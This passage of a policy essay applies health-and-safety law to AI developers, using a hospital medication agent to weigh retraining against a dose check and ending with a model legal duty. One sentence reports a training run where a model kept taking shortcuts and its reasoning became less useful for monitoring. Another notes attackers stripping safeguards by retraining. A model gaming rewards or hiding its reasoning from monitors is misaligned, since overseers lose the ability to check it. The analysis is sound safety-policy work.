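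Patients are members of the public. If HSE regarded their risk as low and used a factor of 2, the developer would have to install the check at a ratio of 1.4 but not at 2.8. With a factor of 3 or 10, it would have to install the check either way. The order of assessment affects the outcome only when the factor falls between the two ratios, but a developer that wanted to avoid the expense could choose the order that gives the higher ratio.

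The order also changes the result for retraining. If retraining costs £1 million a year and comes first, it prevents 40 harms worth £2 million, twice its cost. If the check is already in place, only 8 harms remain, and retraining prevents 4 of them, worth £200,000, a fifth of its cost. Comparing combinations of safeguards is fairer. Both safeguards together cost £6 million and prevent 76 harms worth £3.8 million, so their cost is 1.6 times their benefit. The developer should still assess each safeguard separately, because combined figures can make a poor safeguard look worthwhile when it is paired with a good one.

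Uncertainty about the error rate could matter more than the order of the safeguards. If the true rate is one harmful edit in 10,000, then 200 harms remain after retraining. The check prevents 180 of them, a benefit of £9 million, so it is worth buying on cost alone.

### When both safeguards fail together

The figure of 4 remaining harms assumes that the check stops 90% of the errors the agent still makes. It will stop fewer if the agent and the check fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common mode failure. Suppose both read the patient's weight from the same hospital record. If someone has typed 80 kilograms for a child who weighs 18, the agent orders far too high a dose and the check approves it.

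Suppose the check misses every harm that comes from such a shared cause, and still stops 90% of the rest.

| Share of the 40 harms with a shared cause | Harms the check stops | Harms left | Check's cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 4 | 2.8 |
| A quarter | 27 | 13 | 3.7 |
| Half | 18 | 22 | 5.6 |

If a quarter of the harms come from a shared cause, the check stops 67.5% of them instead of 90%, and more than three times as many patients are harmed as the developer expected. The same flaw also raises the ratio above 3, which makes it easier to argue against buying the check. The better response is to repair it. The check could take the weight from a separate measurement on the ward, or reject weights that are implausible for the patient's age.

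The developer could easily miss the problem in testing. If every test patient has the correct weight on file, the check will score 90% no matter how many real records are wrong, so the test set needs faulty records as well as faulty edits.

Safeguards for AI models can share weaknesses that are hard to see. A second model built on the same data as the agent may misread the same abbreviation. In Google's training run, a misplaced penalty failed to reduce shortcuts and made the model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, and the pair resisted several attacks better than either did alone. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information in the prompt.

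## Turning the principles into legal duties on AI developers

A hospital that uses the medication agent already has health and safety duties for it. Most British safety law sets goals without prescribing methods, so it applies whatever technology an employer uses, as HSE explains. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risks and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the hospital owes duties to its nurses under section 2 and to its patients under section 3, which covers people outside the workforce whom the business may affect. The hospital must follow the nine principles when it chooses measures to meet these duties.

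The developer is in a different position, because it employs none of the people its agent might harm.

### Section 6 and the supplier of AI software

Section 6 of the Act applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is designed to be safe when someone uses it at work. They must also test it, give customers adequate information, and update that information if a serious risk becomes known. The section does not specify whose safety it protects, so it arguably covers the patient as well as the nurse.

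In May 2018 Lord Stevenson of Balmacara asked the government whether section 6 applied to AI software that controls physical things, designs articles for the workplace or supports human decisions. The government answered that the section "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software", without addressing the three uses separately (HL8200, reproduced by Parallel Parliament). It added that the Act prescribes no particular tests, so suppliers must develop their own tests that are good enough to demonstrate safety. This is only the government's reading, and a court could still decide that software is not an "article".

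Section 6 covers only matters within the supplier's control and excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A customer's written promise to take specified safety steps can also relieve the supplier of part of the design duty, but only as far as is reasonable. The hospitals might promise that a pharmacist will check every edit, but that promise should relieve the developer of little if everyone knows that the hospitals cannot spare the 33,000 hours a year.

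Many AI models are developed abroad. For goods designed overseas, the importer is responsible for what the foreign designer did. This rule works for physical goods such as machine parts, but it is unclear who, if anyone, imports a model that a hospital uses on an American server.

Section 6 does not mention the nine principles, but they might apply through section 3. Supplying the agent is part of the developer's business, which may affect patients. If section 3 therefore requires a British developer to protect them, the developer's risk assessment must cover them, and regulation 4 of the 1999 Regulations applies the principles to the measures the developer needs to take. The argument is weakest at its first step, because a court might hold that running the agent is the hospital's business and not the developer's.

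### Designers of buildings

Regulation 9 of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 applies the general principles of prevention directly to designers, who must take them into account when preparing or modifying a design. So far as is reasonably practicable, designers must eliminate foreseeable risks to the people who build, maintain or clean the structure or use it as a workplace. If they cannot eliminate a risk, they must reduce or control it through the design and pass on information about it.

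An architect might, for example, put the air-conditioning units on the ground so that nobody has to service them on the roof. The architect does not employ the maintenance workers and may have finished work on the building years before they arrive. British law already applies the principles to people who control neither the workplace nor the workers, so regulation 9 is a closer precedent for AI developers than the employer's duty. But regulation 9 only requires designers to "take into account" the principles, which is weaker than the "on the basis of" in regulation 4.

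### Carnegie UK's proposal

Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation that works on digital regulation, argued for the 1974 Act as the baseline for regulating AI. It reasoned that a company has too little financial incentive to prevent harm from its AI because some of that harm falls on workers, customers and strangers. A duty of care enforced by a regulator makes the company bear that cost. Section 6 does this for testing by making the supplier that created the risk pay for the tests, since a customer may find the product too complex to assess. Because the duty concerns outcomes, Parliament does not have to rewrite it for each new technology, and regulators can add rules for their own sectors. Carnegie also thought a common baseline would stop companies from claiming that AI is too novel for ordinary scrutiny.

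Its precedent was the Online Safety Bill, which in 2023 was close to becoming law. Carnegie had modelled a duty of care for online platforms on health and safety law, and the government partly adopted it. That is evidence that legislators will apply the approach to software, but the Bill was not yet in force, so it could not show whether the approach works there. There were also long disputes over what the Bill should count as online harm, which Carnegie blamed on the government's failure to follow the precautionary principle. An AI duty confined to health and safety should avoid some of those disputes, because people can usually agree on whether a harm such as a patient's overdose has occurred.

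Enforcement would cost money. Ofcom, which regulates online safety, had authority to recruit 300 staff for that work on top of its existing 1,000. Carnegie wanted the government to fund HSE adequately to enforce section 6 for AI. If inspectors can't judge a developer's tests, letting developers design those tests comes close to letting them decide for themselves whether they have complied.

Carnegie relied on the Act's general duties and did not discuss the nine principles. Its proposal would make developers accountable for the outcome but does not specify which safeguards they should try first.

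### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring and those that serve as safety components of certain products. Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks of these systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as of July 2026. Article 9 does not cite the nine principles, so the matches below are interpretations.

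| Article 9 | Closest principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 9(2): identify and evaluate foreseeable risks | Evaluating risks | Includes misuse and risks to fundamental rights |
| 9(5)(a): eliminate or reduce risks through design | Avoiding risks; combating them at source | Puts reduction on a par with elimination |
| 9(5)(b): mitigate and control risks that cannot be eliminated | Collective measures | No preference for collective measures over individual ones |
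| 9(5)(c): inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them | Instructions to workers | The provider instructs another organisation |
| 9(5), closing words: consider the deployer's likely knowledge and training | Adapting work to the individual | Concerns an expected user, not a known worker |

Substitution has no clear counterpart. A provider need not ask whether a simpler model would do, unless that question counts as part of design.

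Commentators disagree about whether Article 9(5) ranks design, mitigation and information. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German engineering association, denies that the article sets any priority. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* treats the sequence as a hierarchy. The wording supports a partial ranking. Mitigation is for risks that "cannot be eliminated", so the provider must first try to eliminate risks through design, much as the Directive puts avoidance before evaluation. Information falls outside this ranking because the provider must supply it in every case.

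A provider that only warns about a risk it could feasibly have designed out fails to meet Article 9(5)(a), whether or not design ranks above information. This limits the practical importance of the disagreement over ranking.

### How far must a provider go?

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable because there is always one more measure to add. European rules on medical devices used the same phrase, and the Commission had insisted that it left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risks, and some consultants advised their clients to keep cost calculations in a separate document.

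The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead. It also wanted providers to accept only risks "reasonably judged" acceptable, and to weigh safeguards against the system's benefits. The final text includes the feasibility phrase but neither of the other changes.

On a literal reading, technical feasibility does not depend on cost, so a safeguard can be feasible even if it is extremely expensive. Cost may still be relevant because Article 9 requires "appropriate and targeted" measures and a residual risk that is acceptable, not minimal. Teichmann interprets the result as close to the British test of gross disproportion, but Article 9 does not state that test, and a court might not read it into the text.

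Whether the law requires the hospital agent's dose check could depend on how the check is classified. After retraining, the check cost 2.8 times its benefit. If it counts as part of the system's design, Article 9(5)(a) seems to require it, because it is feasible. If it counts as a mitigation, Article 9(5)(b) requires it only "where appropriate", and the developer can argue about the cost.

Article 9(3) narrows the duty further by confining the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. This restriction resembles section 6's limit to matters within the supplier's control, and it sensibly spares a developer from answering for a hospital's staffing. But it fits badly with the principle of avoiding risks. If no design or warning would much reduce a serious risk, the remaining option is not to sell the system,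 yet on a literal reading Article 9 does not cover that risk.

### A draft standard with a ranking

A clearer ranking may come from prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management for AI. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version that Europe's standards bodies issued in May, has a clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control". VDE lists three steps:

1. Inherently safe design.
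2. Protective measures.
3. User information and training, as a last resort.

VDE described the standard in February, so the details may have changed by May. Under this ranking, retraining the agent would probably count as design and the dose check as a protective measure, which would reverse the order the York engineers recommend. A provider could reply that the check is also part of the design, since Article 9 concerns the whole system, not just the model.

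The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. It defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. The newest methods of filtering training data would probably not qualify as state of the art yet.

The standard is still a draft. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November 2026 as the period for public comment in Germany, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Providers could still show compliance in another way, so the ranking would be a strong default but not mandatory.

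The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the delay in the standards as one reason. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, whether or not the standards are ready by then. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* includes medical devices among the regulated products.

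### General-purpose models

Article 9 does not cover the general-purpose model on which a high-risk system may run. For the most capable of these models, the EU has a voluntary Code of Practice. Measure 5.1 of its safety chapter calls for "appropriate" safeguards, such as filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and releasing a model in stages. It does not rank them, so a developer could choose an output filter without first explaining why it had left dangerous material in the training data.

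The Code does better on the principle of a coherent overall prevention policy. Under Commitment 8, a provider must decide who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work of managing it, who oversees that work and who provides assurance, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. The provider must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

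California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the safeguards. Disclosure can expose a poor choice, but the law does not prohibit it.

### Control after release

An employer can inspect the factory, move a machine's guard and stop the machine. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has similar control, since it can withdraw a permission overnight from every hospital that uses the model. If a developer publishes the model's weights, it gives up that control permanently, so it seems unfair to hold it to an employer's duty for that model.

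But section 6 has never depended on that kind of control. A saw manufacturer cannot control how customers use its saws, so its duty mainly covers what it does before the sale. An AI developer also controls whether to publish the weights, and because it cannot reverse publication, it has reason to take more care beforehand.

This reply works less well for deliberate misuse, because Section 6 concerns articles that people use at work, not criminals who strip out a model's safeguards. A duty on open-weight developers would have to cover foreseeable misuse, as Article 9 does, and discount any safeguard that a few hundred steps of further training can remove.

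### Workers and the public

An employer knows who its workers are and can train and consult them, but a developer may put millions of strangers at risk, including some who have never used its product. Section 3 shows that British law can protect people even when the duty holder doesn't know who they are. The developer can estimate the risk to patients without knowing any of them.

Consultation is harder to apply to AI developers. Workers have safety representatives, but the public has no equivalent. The hospital developer could consult nurses, pharmacists and patient groups, and their advice would help with medication errors. It is much less clear whom a developer should consult about a model that might help someone make a virus.

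### Beyond the workplace

Section 6 would cover an agent used in a hospital, but probably not a chatbot that gives a parent at home the wrong dose of medicine for a child, even if both run on the same model.

Parliament has already extended the section once, in 1987, to cover fairground equipment that entertains the public. A company that designs a roller coaster therefore has a duty concerning its safety for passengers who are not at work. Parliament could also extend the section to products for home use, but it would have to pass a law to do so, because "article for use at work" cannot be read to include them.

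### A model duty

The following draft is original and does not come from any law or published proposal.

1. A developer must design, train, test and release its AI systems so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, they expose nobody to foreseeable risks to health or safety, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
2. The developer must choose its safeguards on the basis of the general principles of prevention. It must first consider leaving out the capability, tool or permission that creates the risk, and may rely on instructions only for the risk that other reasonably practicable safeguards leave behind.
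3. In choosing between safeguards, the developer must take into account how good the evidence is that each one works.
4. The duty extends to matters within the developer's control, which include the decision to release. A developer that publishes a model's weights must assume that others will remove any safeguard they can easily remove.
5. The developer must review its choices before training a new model and whenever significant new evidence appears.

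The third clause is there because of the York engineers' argument. Without this clause, a developer could choose retraining over a dose check simply because retraining is closer to the source of the risk.

An inspector would learn most from a record of the safeguards that the developer rejected, since the finished product contains only the ones the developer kept. For the hospital agent, the record should include the reason the agent is still allowed to edit each type of order, and the costs and benefits of retraining and the dose check, separately and together. The inspector would also ask for error rates with their margins of uncertainty, tests that used faulty patient records, and pharmacists' reviews of finished orders. If the developer had published the weights, the inspector would ask how long the safeguards lasted when testers tried to remove them by further training.

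The developer should also be able to name whoever had the authority to stop the release, and to produce the warnings it sent to hospitals after it discovered a serious fault. The developer would have to prove, as under the 1974 Act, that a safeguard it rejected was not reasonably practicable, so a gap in the record would count against it.
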